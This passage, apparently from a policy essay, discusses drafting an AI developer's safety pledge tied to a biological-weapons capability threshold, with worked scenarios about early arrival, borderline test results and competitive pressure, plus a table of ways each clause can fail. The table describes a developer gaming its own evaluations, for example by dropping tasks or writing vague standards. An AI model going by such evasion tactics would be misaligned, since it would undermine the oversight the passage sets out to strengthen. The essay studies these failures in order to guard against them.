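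A drafter could choose panel members using Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers. Reviewers must have experience of testing dangerous capabilities, good reasons to be candid, and no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. A reviewing organisation should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. These reviewers can comment publicly on the company's decision but cannot block it. But the panel in clause 6 can refuse a request, so the developer should appoint its members for fixed terms and pay them in advance. Otherwise the developer could replace them as soon as it expected a refusal.

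### Three surprises

Suppose a developer publishes the complete pledge in January 2027, when it expects a model to reach the threshold in about 2030.

*Early arrival.* In June 2027 the developer can no longer rule out that its next large training run will cross the threshold. It has not published a safeguard standard, so clause 4 blocks the run. The developer spends five months writing the standard and then starts the run, and the model crosses the threshold in February 2028. The filters work, but the security does not.

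The executives correctly point out that hardly any forecaster expected this before 2030. Under clauses 1 and 2 that makes no difference, because the developer accepted the risk of early arrival. The developer keeps testing the model and working on security, and sells its older models in the meantime. If the security work is still unfinished in February 2030, the panel can consider other ways to achieve the same protection.

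Now suppose the developer is not sure whether the model has crossed the threshold. Its main test asks volunteers without advanced training to complete harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. It has set the threshold at 30 per cent of volunteers succeeding with the model's help. In a trial with 90 volunteers, 24 per cent succeed, with a confidence interval of 15 to 33 per cent.

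The average is below the threshold, but the interval includes the threshold, so the result counts as a crossing under clause 3. The developer recruits another 180 volunteers. Across all 270, the success rate is 23 per cent, with an interval of about 17 to 29 after a correction for checking the results twice. This puts the model below the threshold, so the halt ends, after delaying the developer by several months. Under clause 5, the developer could not avoid the delay by dropping the tasks on which the model did best.

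Suppose instead that the model has clearly crossed the threshold, and two competitors release similar models with weak filters while the developer is still working on its security. Clause 2 lets the developer use its own model internally to build defences, perhaps software that helps DNA manufacturers recognise dangerous orders, but only after it has told its staff, its board and the government that it cannot show the model to be safe.

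The developer loses customers, and after three months its executives ask the panel for permission to release. The panel must refuse, because competition is a listed event and clause 6 rules out release without the safeguards in any case.

The pledge is most likely to lead to the wrong decision when the developer's filters work, its competitors' do not, and some customers would be better off with its model. A drafter persuaded by this case could allow release once the filters pass an outside test, even if the security is unfinished. But a wider release would make the model more valuable to steal, and a thief could remove the filters. Every developer would also have an incentive to wait for the first careless competitor and then claim the exception. The stricter wording seems better for a danger as severe as a biological weapon, though it could be too strict for an ability that causes limited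 and repairable harm.

### How each clause can fail

A developer can follow all six steps and still have a pledge that doesn't work. Outsiders could see some failures, especially if the developer publishes its test results and a record of its changes.

| Part of the pledge | How it can fail | What would show the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The duty | The developer describes ordinary training as work on safeguards | The computing power it uses on the model barely falls during a halt |
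| Clause 1: foreseen events | The list leaves out an awkward risk | Competitors' frameworks discuss the risk at length |
| Clause 2: who bears them | The developer has accepted a risk that makes halting dangerous for the public | Independent experts with nothing to gain also ask for a change |
| Clause 3: unclear tests | False alarms become routine, and the developer starts to test less thoroughly | Outside teams easily get better results from the same models |
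| Clause 4: default halt | The developer publishes a vague standard so that it can resume training | Two experts apply the standard to the same safeguards and reach opposite answers |
| Clause 5: amendments | The developer weakens the pledge just before a model comes near, or presents an old model as a new one | Changes cluster shortly before large training runs, or the "new" model shares most of its training with the old one |
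| Clause 6: unlisted events | The panel is too friendly, and exceptions become permanent | It never refuses a request, or keeps renewing the same permission |

A problem inside the company would be harder to notice. The more serious the consequences of crossing a threshold, the more everyone involved will want the model to be below it. Karnofsky says Anthropic's risk assessments came under this kind of pressure. People may yield to it without lying, by choosing the more comfortable of two reasonable interpretations. Scores that repeatedly fall just short of the threshold would be a warning sign, but an outsider would need to see the unpublished results to be sure.

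In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access similar to an employee's, and says that Anthropic has begun to work with some. They could watch the developer choose its tests and interpret the results. The pledge should let them report directly to the panel, because an evaluator who is allowed to report problems only to the company's managers cannot do much about them.
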